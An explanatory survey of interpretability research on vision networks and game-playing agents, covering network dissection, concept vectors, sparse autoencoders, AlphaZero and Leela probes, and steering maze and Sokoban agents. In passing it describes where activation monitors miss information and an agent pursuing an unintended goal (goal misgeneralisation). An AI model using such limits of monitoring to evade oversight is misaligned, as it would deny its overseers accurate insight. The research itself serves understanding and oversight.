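A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image and records how strongly each one responds at each position. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel's brightness from that of the pixel to its right turns a row with brightness 0, 0, 5, 5 into 0, 5, 0, so it responds only at the edge between dark and light. The grid of responses from one filter is called a channel, and the next layer's filters take all the channels as input. In a layer with 256 channels, each position in the image has a vector of 256 numbers, which researchers can use as the input to a probe or an SAE.

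AlexNet, VGG and InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) have no skip connections, so results on them show whether the tools work without a residual stream. ResNet and ConvNeXt do have skip connections, so success there shows only that the tools don't need attention.

### Matching channels to concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, counted how many of a network's channels match a concept that people would recognise. They merged several collections of labelled images, in which most labels mark the exact pixels that show an object, a part, a material or a colour. They then scored each channel in three steps:

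1. Find the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images.
2. Enlarge the channel's grid to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold.
3. For each concept, calculate the Jaccard similarity between the marked and labelled regions (their overlap as a share of the area they cover together), with both areas summed over the images.

A channel counts as a detector if it scores above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size reach it by sharing about 8% of their area. But high scores are hard to get because the channel is active in so few places. A channel that marked 0.5% of the total area, all of it inside a concept that covers 5%, would score only 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

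They also asked people whether the labels described the image patches that activated each channel most. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, the rates were lower, at 37% and 82%, partly because the image collection has few labels for simple patterns.

The detectors a network develops depend on its task. A version of AlexNet trained to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors. ResNet had the most detectors of the four designs tested, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. But ResNet is also deeper and wider, and tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer gave it more detectors too, so this ranking isn't good evidence that skip connections help.

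### What a rotation destroys

An earlier study had found that single units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. If so, labelling individual channels would be arbitrary. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new channel was a weighted sum of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts detected by at least one channel fell by 80%.

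The network's accuracy cannot fall, because the next layer could first undo the rotation. All the information and the concept directions are still there. Suppose a layer has one channel for dogs and one for cars, so a dog gives (3, 0) and a car gives (0, 3). Rotating by 45 degrees turns these into (2.12, 2.12) and (−2.12, 2.12). The second channel now responds equally to dogs and cars, so it detects neither. But rotating the dog probe (1, 0) in the same way gives (0.71, 0.71), which still produces 3 for the dog and 0 for the car.

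The experiment shows that AlexNet's own channels match concepts better than random directions do. It doesn't show that they are the best directions, and the count would not include a concept spread over several channels. It also doesn't test whether the network uses its detectors.

Training can change how well concepts line up with channels. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, slightly raised AlexNet's accuracy but left it with far fewer detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns. A researcher who inspected only single units might conclude that such a network had learned fewer concepts, even though a linear probe could still find the ones they missed.

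### Concept activation vectors

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) looked for directions rather than units. To find the direction for stripes, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. It is the weight vector w of a linear probe, scaled to length 1.

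The next step measures whether the class score depends on that direction. If g is the gradient of the "zebra" score, meaning the rate at which the score changes with each entry of the activation, then the sensitivity to stripes is

S = g·v

This is the effect, per unit length, of a very small steering vector. The method, called TCAV, computes the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

In the earlier film-review example, the probe direction was (2, 1) and the next layer's only input was x − 2y, whose gradient is (1, −2). The sensitivity is proportional to 2·1 + 1·(−2) = 0, so TCAV would correctly show that moving along the probe direction doesn't change the output, however accurate the probe is.

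Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a CAV, so Kim and colleagues retrain the classifier, typically 500 times, against different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras at one layer but failed this test. Wherever concepts passed, "striped" was the most important.

Kim and colleagues also tested the score where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written across them, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Then they tested the networks on pictures without captions to see how much each one relied on the picture itself. TCAV's scores closely followed the results. They also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect the output most. The participants correctly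 judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

Kim and colleagues also tested a medical network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The network gave weight to aneurysms in grade 1 cases, although doctors associate them with a higher grade. This fits with the network often grading mild cases as moderate. A doctor who saw the result wanted to correct the network.

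### How far to trust a concept vector

A CAV depends on the pictures chosen to define it. When Kim and colleagues used a "CEO" vector to sort pictures of stripes, the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because of the suits in the CEO pictures. They present this as a way to find bias in a set of examples, but it is also a problem for anyone who wants to measure only the concept itself. The significance test doesn't solve this problem, because the repeated runs replace the random pictures but keep the concept pictures. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) studies deliberate attacks on concept-based tools.

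Training the classifier against related concepts instead of random pictures can partly solve this problem. For example, training it to separate stripes from dots and meshes gives a vector that can't rely on features that all textures share. The vector could still rely on suits if only the striped pictures contained them.

Results also depend on the layer. Probes for colour were accurate throughout the networks, while probes for objects improved in later layers. Sensitivity to stripes appeared in earlier layers, but sensitivity to race in the "ping-pong ball" class grew towards the output. Kim and colleagues avoided picking a convenient layer by testing every layer of GoogLeNet. However, more tests also produce more false positives, and their statistical correction allows for only two hypotheses.

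TCAV also doesn't measure the size of the effect. A concept that slightly raises the zebra score of every zebra image gets a perfect TCAV score of 1, while one that greatly raises the zebra score for half the images and lowers it for the rest gets 0.5. And because the gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change in the activations, a high TCAV score doesn't guarantee that a full-sized steering vector will work.

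### Editing image generators

Larger edits are easier to judge in a network that produces pictures, because researchers can see whether the intended object appears. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (*GAN Dissection*, 2018) adapted network dissection to GANs, in which a generator network turns a random vector into an image. They first identified units whose activity coincided with a type of object, such as trees. They then forced chosen units off in one version of an image and on in another, and compared how much of the object appeared (*Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, a 2025 survey). The units' causal effect is the average difference over many images and positions.

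The match between units and objects shows that the object can be decoded from the units. Switching the units off tests whether the generator uses them, and switching them on tests whether they can steer its output.

Researchers can also edit the random vector that the generator starts from. Kim and colleagues cite work from 2017 that linked the space of these vectors to human concepts to generate pictures with chosen attributes. Moving the vector along a direction linked to an attribute steers the generator through its input. This shows that the generator as a whole responds to the direction in an orderly way, but not how its inner layers represent the attribute.

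### Features that single neurons had hidden

InceptionV1 was the main subject of the Circuits programme, an attempt to explain a vision network neuron by neuron before the field turned to language models. The network's best-studied neurons respond to curves at particular angles. Curves at some angles seemed to have no neuron that detected them, and many other neurons responded to several unrelated things.

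In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the network's first five layers. Some of the resulting curve features matched known neurons, and others filled several of the gaps between those neurons. One neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations split mainly into three features, one for each curve and a combined feature for both. When Gorton raised the sparsity penalty, the combined feature weakened and the other two grew stronger, which suggests that the combined feature was a flaw in the SAE.

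This fits the rotation experiment. Channels are better than random directions, but some concepts lie along directions that combine several channels, and an SAE can find these directions even in a network without a residual stream. The evidence is limited, though. Gorton presents chosen examples and doesn't claim to show systematically that they are typical. Gorton also didn't edit the network, so the study doesn't show whether later layers use the new curve features.

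InceptionV1's layers split into parallel branches of filters, and in two of the five layers Gorton had trained the SAE on a single branch, assuming that each feature would stay within one. In SAEs trained on whole layers, even the most specialised feature had only about 80% of its weight on that branch. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also gives examples of features that spread across layers. An SAE trained on one part of such a network can therefore miss features.

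### Convolution and attention side by side

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, and on three vision transformers. They found that standard SAEs are unstable. When they trained two SAEs on the transformer DINOv2, changing only the random seed, the best-matched dictionary entries had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means identical directions. They proposed the archetypal SAE, which requires every dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real activations. A version that slightly relaxes this requirement raised the average similarity to 0.93.

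The table compares standard and archetypal SAEs on two other scores. Alignment measures how closely the best-matching dictionary entry points in the same direction as the final layer's weights for each class, where 1 is a perfect match. Object detection measures how accurately the best single feature indicates whether a given object is present in a collage of four objects. Fel and colleagues ran each test on only some of the networks.

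| Network | Type | Alignment, standard | Alignment, archetypal | Object detection, standard | Object detection, archetypal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 0.31 | 0.61 | 82% | 96% |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 0.17 | 0.40 | – | – |
| ViT | Transformer | 0.29 | 0.37 | 83% | 96% |
| SigLIP | Transformer | – | – | 83% | 96% |
| DINOv2 | Transformer | – | – | 81% | 95% |

Convolutional networks don't consistently score worse than the transformer, ViT. ResNet50 scores higher than ViT on alignment and ConvNeXt scores lower with standard SAEs, so the two convolutional networks differ more from each other than either does from ViT.

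Both scores are hard to interpret on their own. A low alignment score isn't necessarily a failure, because an SAE may represent a rabbit by its ears and paws rather than by one rabbit direction. The 82% on object detection is less impressive than it sounds, and the gain to 96% is more meaningful. With 20 kinds of object and four in each collage, a feature that never activated would be right 80% of the time if all kinds were equally common, or 56% of the time with nine kinds.

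It is harder still to compare architectures by how interpretable their features are. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) trained SAEs on a ConvNeXt and two vision-language models. It found that a popular score for whether a feature has a single meaning depends strongly on the network that supplies the image embeddings, and is too high when those embeddings are concentrated in a few directions. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found that established interpretability scores do not correlate with one another or with an automated score that the team validated in a user study. They tested only transformers, but there is no obvious reason to trust the same scores more on convolutional networks.

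### When researchers edit the features

None of those scores involves a causal intervention. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) reports causal interventions on a ConvNeXt that identifies 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma chose eight SAE features that responded mainly to recognisable parts, such as landing gear or the struts between a biplane's wings, and tested each on the 50 image patches that activated it most.

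Blurring the patch and its surroundings lowered the correct class's score by 4.50 on average and changed the prediction in 22.0% of cases. Blurring a random region of the same size lowered it by 1.07 and changed 4.5% of predictions. So the features pointed to parts of the image that mattered. But when Sharma set the feature itself to zero across the whole image, the score fell by only 0.098, and no prediction changed. Zeroing it only at the position where it was strongest lowered the score by 0.007, partly because the network averages 49 positions before it classifies, which divides the effect of a change at one position by 49.

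Sharma concludes that the evidence for each class is spread over many features. A blur damages all the features in a region at once, whereas the edit removed only one. The SAE may also have divided the evidence too finely, because rebuilding 99.8% of the variation in the activations may have taken many features. Eight hand-picked features in one network are too few to show which explanation is right.

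If the evidence is spread out, editing groups of features should work better. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) reports a result of this kind in attention-based vision models, which have a token that summarises the whole image. The method changes one SAE feature of that token by editing many SAE features of the image patches that contribute to it. In tests on 128 target features, this controlled the target more consistently than pushing the patches along the raw gradient and affected other features less. The effect levelled off only after the method included about 128 patch features. However, the tests measured changes in SAE features, which are weaker evidence of control than changes in the model's final output.

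## What can be read from AlphaZero and similar game players?

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses a convolutional network, as do InceptionV1 and the other image classifiers. Those classifiers learned from pictures that people had labelled, which may be why their features match human concepts. AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so human labelling can't explain the results on it.

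### The network and the search

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied the chess version. Its input is an 8×8 grid with 119 channels, which record the current position, the seven before it, and details such as castling rights. Twenty blocks then process the grid, each with two layers of 3×3 filters and a skip connection. Every block outputs 256 numbers per square, or 16,384 in all:

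h(l+1) = ReLU(h(l) + F(h(l)))

Because of the ReLU, this residual stream isn't a pure sum. If a steering vector pushed an entry far below zero, the next block would reset it to zero, and part of the edit would disappear.

Two small networks, called heads, take the output of the last block. The policy head gives each move a probability, and the value head predicts the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win).

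AlphaZero chooses moves with a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many lines of play from the current position. The policy head's probabilities guide which moves the search tries, and the value head estimates how good the resulting positions are. The simulations gradually concentrate on the moves that score well, and the program usually plays the move visited most, which may differ from the policy head's top choice.

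During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move. The network learned to predict the search's move probabilities and the result of the game, and the improved network then guided the search in later games.

### Two hundred chess concepts

McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with a hand-written evaluation function, and programmed another 116 themselves. Some are simple, such as whether a player has a bishop on each colour of square. Others, such as king safety, combine many features of the position. Because these functions are programs, the researchers could label 100,000 training positions from human games automatically.

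For each concept, the team trained a linear probe at every block and at many points during the network's million training steps. The probes minimised

(average squared error) + λ·(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The sparsity penalty, like the one in an SAE, pushes most of the probe's 16,384 weights to zero. McGrath and colleagues plotted the scores by block and training step, so each plot shows what the network learned, when, and where in the network the concept can be decoded.

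They scored probes for numerical concepts by r², the share of variation the probe explains. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe that is right 90% of the time therefore scores 0.8.

| Concept | Probe results in the trained network |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score for the position | r² above 0.75 after block 10, from 64,000 training steps onwards |
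| One side can capture the other's queen | High accuracy, rising over the early blocks |
| The opponent threatens checkmate in one move | High accuracy, rising throughout the network |
| Stockfish's overall threat score | Fairly low, with a peak at an early block and then a sharp drop |
| Stockfish's imbalance score, which compares the two sides' mix of pieces | Peak at an early block, then a sharp drop |
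| Number of a player's pawns on the same colour of square as their only bishop | Low even at its peak |

A high probe score doesn't show that the network computed the concept, since the probe might read it straight from the board. The plots therefore include two baselines, the raw input (block zero) and an untrained network (training step zero), as McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) explain in the journal version of the study. Scores for many concepts were low on both and began to rise sharply at around 32,000 steps, when the network's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. Probes trained on random labels, a third baseline, scored zero everywhere. A second training run produced much the same plots, although separate runs settled on different replies to one common opening.

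### Why some concepts decoded poorly

A probe can score poorly on a concept that the network does represent, because the sparsity penalty can lower the score. Suppose one channel marks the square where a player can capture the opponent's queen. A probe with equal weights on all 64 squares of that channel would read the concept perfectly. But the penalty increases with each weight added, so the probe may keep only the squares where queens are most often in danger. Pawn concepts were especially likely to score poorly, and McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty has a similar effect on them because there are more pawns than other pieces.

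When a score peaks and then drops, the network may have used the information and discarded it, or changed it into a form that a linear probe can't read. Either way, a monitor that reads only the last block would miss the information.

Some of the probe's errors seem to reflect a real difference between what AlphaZero's network represents and Stockfish's total score, which the probe was trained to predict. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where this probe was most wrong. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a capture in the middle of an exchange because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so its network has to account for the capture.

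### Decodable, but is it used?

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the value head's output from the concepts. When they used only the difference between the two sides in the number of each type of piece, the implied piece values took about 128,000 training steps to approach the ones chess players use. Among the broader concepts, material mattered first, and king safety and mobility became important later. This links the concepts to the network's evaluations, but only by correlation. The value head could depend on something else that usually accompanies king safety.

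The study didn't involve editing activations, so it shows that the concepts are decodable but not that the network uses them or that anyone could steer with them. The paper explains that a clean test is difficult because changing the board changes several concepts at once. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, removing the queen also puts the king in check. Editing the activation avoids this problem but may create a pattern that the later blocks have never received.

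### Looking without labels

Probes can find only concepts that someone has defined. To look for others, McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the 256 numbers on each square as a weighted sum of 36 factors, where neither the weights nor the factors' entries can be negative. Because it uses far fewer factors than there are numbers per square, this method can't separate a large number of overlapping features, which SAEs are meant to do.

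It still found some recognisable patterns. One factor in the first block marked squares that a player's pieces could reach by moving at most three squares diagonally. A 3×3 filter covers only a square and its neighbours, so the network needs several blocks to compute a long diagonal. In the third block, another factor counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Most factors in the later blocks remain unexplained. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* looks for concepts that human players don't yet have.

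### The search can overrule the network

Even a complete account of the network wouldn't fully explain AlphaZero's play, because the search makes the final choice. Suppose the policy head favours capturing a rook. The value head gives 0.6 for the position after the capture and 0.2 for the position after a quiet move. The search then finds a reply that lowers the first value to −0.8, while the best reply to the quiet move leaves 0.1. If each move gets ten simulations, one that stops before the reply and nine that include it, the averages are

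capture: (0.6 − 9 × 0.8) / 10 = −0.66

quiet move: (0.2 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.11

If AlphaZero's network favours a capture but the program plays a quiet move, a probe on the current position's activations could correctly show the network's preference and still wrongly predict the program's move.

The search tree holds the missing information and is easier to read than an activation, because it consists of legal positions with a visit count and an average value for each move. To monitor the whole agent, a researcher could record the tree and run the probes on every position in it. This would be harder with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, because its tree contains latent states that the network predicts.

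### Hex players that acted before the probes could tell

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) compares probe results with how agents play Hex, a game in which two players fill cells until one has a chain across the board. The study uses AlphaZero-style agents that Andy Jones had trained. The main agent's network has eight layers of 512 neurons. It receives the 9×9 board as a flat list, so it has to learn which cells are neighbours.

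The study covered nine concepts. One is the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them, so if the opponent fills one, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other. For each concept, Lovering and colleagues trained linear probes on boards with and without the pattern. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board by a fixed rule and trained the probes again. The scrambled boards hold the same information but no meaningful Hex patterns, so the drop in accuracy on them measures selectivity, as in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.

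Further tests used 100 boards built for each concept to check whether the agent could use it. In the bridge test, the opponent fills one of the two cells, and the agent loses unless it fills the other.

By the end of training, the agent could use all seven of the concepts that call for a particular move, and the probes could generally detect them. It did worse on the other two, which concern cells that aren't worth filling because they can't affect the result. It filled such cells in 25% of tests, and the probes for these concepts were weaker too. The agent may have recognised these cells but had no reason to avoid filling them, because training rewards a win equally however long it takes. In one winning position, it took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 games.

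The agent's play began to improve before the probe scores did. Agents with search also passed the playing tests earlier in training than the policy network alone. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds a concept first, and the network absorbs it later as it learns to imitate the search. A probe partway through training could therefore miss a concept that the agent already uses to win games. The exact delay is uncertain because they counted a 5% rise over the starting value as an improvement, and that rise may not mean the same thing for a probe as for a playing test. They also didn't edit the activations, so the study doesn't show whether the agent's play depends on what the probes found.

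### Looking ahead inside Leela

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program based on AlphaZero's design. Its older networks are convolutional, but newer ones are transformers that treat each of the 64 squares as a token. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a 15-layer transformer with the search switched off, to find out whether it considers future moves or relies only on patterns in the current position.

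"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each board that altered the best move. They then patched activations from the changed board into Leela's run on the original, one square at a time. At layer 10, patching the square of White's second move (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving out that square, the first move's destination and the square they had changed, patching the most important remaining square in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by only 0.55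 on average.

They also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first move. Removing this one link, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.

A probe could identify White's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. It scores each square y by comparing its activation with the activation at the first move's destination, t:

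score(y) = (U·h_y)·(V·h_t) + c

Here U and V are learned matrices. The direction the probe reads on square y depends on the activations at t, so the probe isn't linear in the whole set of activations. A standard linear probe might miss a plan that the network stores as a relation between two squares.

Together, the experiments show that Leela both represents future moves and uses them, which goes further than the AlphaZero and Hex studies. But they cover only difficult puzzles that Leela solved, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply didn't land on the same square as the first move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines, but that this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on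 puzzles it calls "forgotten" and concluded that learned priors can override look-ahead in the final choice of move.

Only some of these methods need a transformer. AlphaZero has no equivalent of the attention link, but its convolutional network also keeps a separate list of numbers for each square, so researchers could run the same patching test on it. Leela's older convolutional networks would allow a closer comparison between the two architectures.

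### Sparse features in a newer Leela

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, also applied relatives of SAEs to Leela. They trained transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input through a few active features, for the network's feed-forward layers and a similar tool for its attention layers. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature or neuron responded to the same thing. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and single neurons 2.05.

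Because chess has exact rules, Lin and colleagues could also use a program to check their descriptions of the features. A feature for "the player's pawn can capture this piece" fitted its description in 97.0% of the cases where it was active, and it was active in 86.6% of the cases that fitted. For a feature for checkmate threats by the opponent's queen, the figures were only 67.0% and 10.0%, so a detector based on this feature alone would miss most of the threats. They attribute such low coverage to the concept being split among several features.

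Lin and colleagues then removed features one at a time and measured how the move probabilities changed. In one position, White could checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move only 28.8%, and gave a pawn capture 35.8%. They traced the checkmate's low probability to features that gave too much weight to defending around another pawn. This is causal evidence about the network, though from a single position. It would be a poor guide to how Leela plays with search on, because the search would find the checkmate as soon as it tried the queen move.

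## Can editing activations change what an agent pursues?

A chess program has only one goal, winning, so the experiments on AlphaZero and Leela could not show whether an edit can replace one goal with another. Testing this requires an agent with at least two possible destinations. Here, an agent "pursues" a destination if it heads there from many starting points and in many settings.

### A maze agent with two destinations

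*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a convolutional network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. The network receives an image of the maze and assigns probabilities to moving up, down, left and right and to staying put. It has skip connections but no attention.

During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 block of squares in the top-right corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend.

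Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A regression on three distances, including the number of steps from that square to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The network went to the cheese more often when it was nearby.

About halfway through the network, each activation has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid laid over the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at examples and found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They tested these with activation patching, replacing the values in all 11 with those from a run on another maze. The network's preferred action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the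 choice mainly through the cheese's location, but they also carry something else.

### Moving the goal with one number

If the network uses these channels to find the cheese, a false cheese signal in one of them should attract it. Mini and colleagues set one entry of one channel to 5.5 and left the other 32,767 numbers in the activation unchanged. The network often walked to the matching part of the maze and passed by the real cheese. The edit didn't work everywhere, and places far from the route between the starting square and the top-right corner were harder to target.

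The measure of success was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct action at each step of the shortest path to the target. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, this score averaged 0.647 over all targets with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. A score of 0.647 on a ten-step path means only about a 1% chance (0.647¹⁰) of walking it without a wrong move, although an agent that strays can still turn back. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

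### Why the cheese vector is not a vector for a goal

Mini and colleagues also made a steering vector from two runs on the same maze, both with the agent at its starting square:

c = h(with cheese) − h(without cheese)

In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting c at every step made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese. In most of the examples inspected, the network behaved as if the cheese were not in the image. But a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. This limit is approximate because it comes from looking at examples.

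Suppose a single cheese channel covers a corridor of five squares and is 1 where the cheese is and 0 elsewhere. With cheese on square 4, the channel is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Without cheese, it is all zeros, so the difference c is also (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Subtracting c removes the signal when the cheese is on square 4, but if the cheese is on square 2, the result is (0, 1, 0, −1, 0), which still has the signal on square 2.

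Averaging over many mazes, the usual way to make a steering vector more general, wouldn't solve the problem. If the cheese is on each square equally often, the average difference is 0.2 on every square, and subtracting it leaves 0.8 on the square with the cheese.

Subtracting the cheese vector, c, removes the network's perception of cheese at one location but doesn't change the circuits that turn that perception into movement. A vector for the goal itself would weaken the pursuit of cheese wherever the cheese was. Adding c instead of subtracting it had no effect, which fits this explanation because the cheese was already visible to the network. If c had measured how strongly the network pursued cheese, adding it should have strengthened the pursuit. To use a vector like c as a safeguard, an operator would have to know in advance where the unwanted target would appear.

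Mini and colleagues also made a second vector, which came closer to representing a goal. They altered a maze so that its open squares reached further into the top-right corner, then subtracted the activation for the original maze from the activation for the altered one. Adding this vector made the network more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the network avoid the corner. A vector from one maze often worked in others. They suggest that the network represents how much priority the corner has. However, the two mazes have different layouts, so the vector may only represent an open path into the corner. The corner also never moves, so this experiment can't show whether the vector represents a goal or a place.

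In the example tested, adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. So the edits could influence which of two destinations the network chose, but it had already learned both destinations in training.

### Reading a plan in Sokoban

Sokoban requires much more planning than going to the cheese. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid and can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* examines an agent made of three convolutional LSTM layers, which keep a gated memory of 32 numbers for every square of the board. The agent updates this memory three times before each move, and each update is called a "tick". The agent is model-free, meaning it has no separate component for predicting how a move will change the board.

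The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if either happened. They labelled each square by what the agent did in the rest of the game. Each probe read only the 32 numbers for its own square, yet it did far better than a probe on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the probe's input barely helped. The agent therefore stores each expected move at the square it concerns.

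The predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board as arrows. Early in a game, these routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In one level, the decoded plan was at first to push a box into a corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, the plan had changed to a longer route that left the corridor open.

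The plans also improve with time. The researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the probes predicted its later moves more accurately over those ticks. In another test, the nearest target was at the entrance to a corridor, and filling it immediately would trap a second box at the far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. This is consistent with the agent searching backwards from the far end, a little further at each tick.

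### Making the agent follow another plan

To test whether the agent uses these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then edited the memory at individual squares:

h(x, y) + w

Here w is the probe's weight vector for the answer they wanted. They added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the squares at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. As a baseline, they repeated the edits with random vectors of about the same length. Each success rate below is an average over five sets of vectors and 200 levels.

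| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, random vectors | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the walking test, the random vectors' success rates varied so much that some must have worked often and others hardly ever. A strong enough disturbance on the short path may sometimes send the agent the other way by itself. The best evidence that the agent uses the decoded plan is therefore the box test at layer 3, where the trained vectors succeeded about 20 times as often as the random ones. After successful edits, the probes also showed a new plan along the long route.

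These rates are higher than the 49.3% that Taufeeque and colleagues achieved with box directions in a similar agent, but every level here already had an alternative route. The edits changed only the route, and the agent still put every box on a target, so the experiment shows control over the agent's plan but not its goal.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* helps explain why an edit to a few squares can redirect a whole plan. It describes a Sokoban network in which each "path channel" stands for pushing a box in one direction. Suppose the channel for "right" covers four squares in a row, with a box on the first, and reads (1, 0, 0, 0). A filter that copies each value one square to the right turns this into (1, 1, 0, 0) at the next tick and then (1, 1, 1, 0). Since a push to the right moves a box one square that way, the filter encodes part of the game's rules.

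Similar filters extend plans backwards from the targets. At an obstacle, the channel becomes negative, and the filters carry the negative value back along the path. This erases the last few steps and lets another route take over, a form of backtracking. If the edited agent works the same way, a vector added at the start of the long route would give these filters something to extend. This account covers only part of the network.

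An agent can form such plans without a recurrent memory. In preliminary work, the same researchers repeated the two-route test on a ResNet agent, which has 24 residual blocks and no memory between moves. Probes for box pushes improved until about the tenth block and probes for the agent's own moves until about the sixteenth, as if each block served as one tick. Edits could redirect this agent too, but the vectors had to be four times as strong.

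Probe accuracy alone was not a reliable guide to where to edit a plan. In the ResNet agent, edits in both tests were very successful at the first block, where the probes were less accurate than at later blocks. In a recurrent agent with nine layers, edits to the box plan worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate at layer 8. Layer 8 may hold a copy of the plan that the agent no longer revises.

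### When the agent sees the result

An edit to an agent changes the world that the agent observes, which affects its next action, much as an edit to a language model changes the text that the model then takes as input. This closed-loop feedback can shrink or enlarge the edit's effect.

Let x be a robot's distance from its usual path. Suppose the robot corrects half of any error at each step, while an edit pushes it sideways by e:

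x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + e

Suppose an edit pushes a robot 1 unit off its path, and the robot's actions halve the error at each step. The error falls to 0.5, then 0.25, and soon disappears. If the edit repeats at every step, the error grows to 1.5, then 1.75, and levels off at 2. If the robot's actions instead increase the error by 20% at each step, a single edit leaves the robot about 6.2 units off its path after ten steps.

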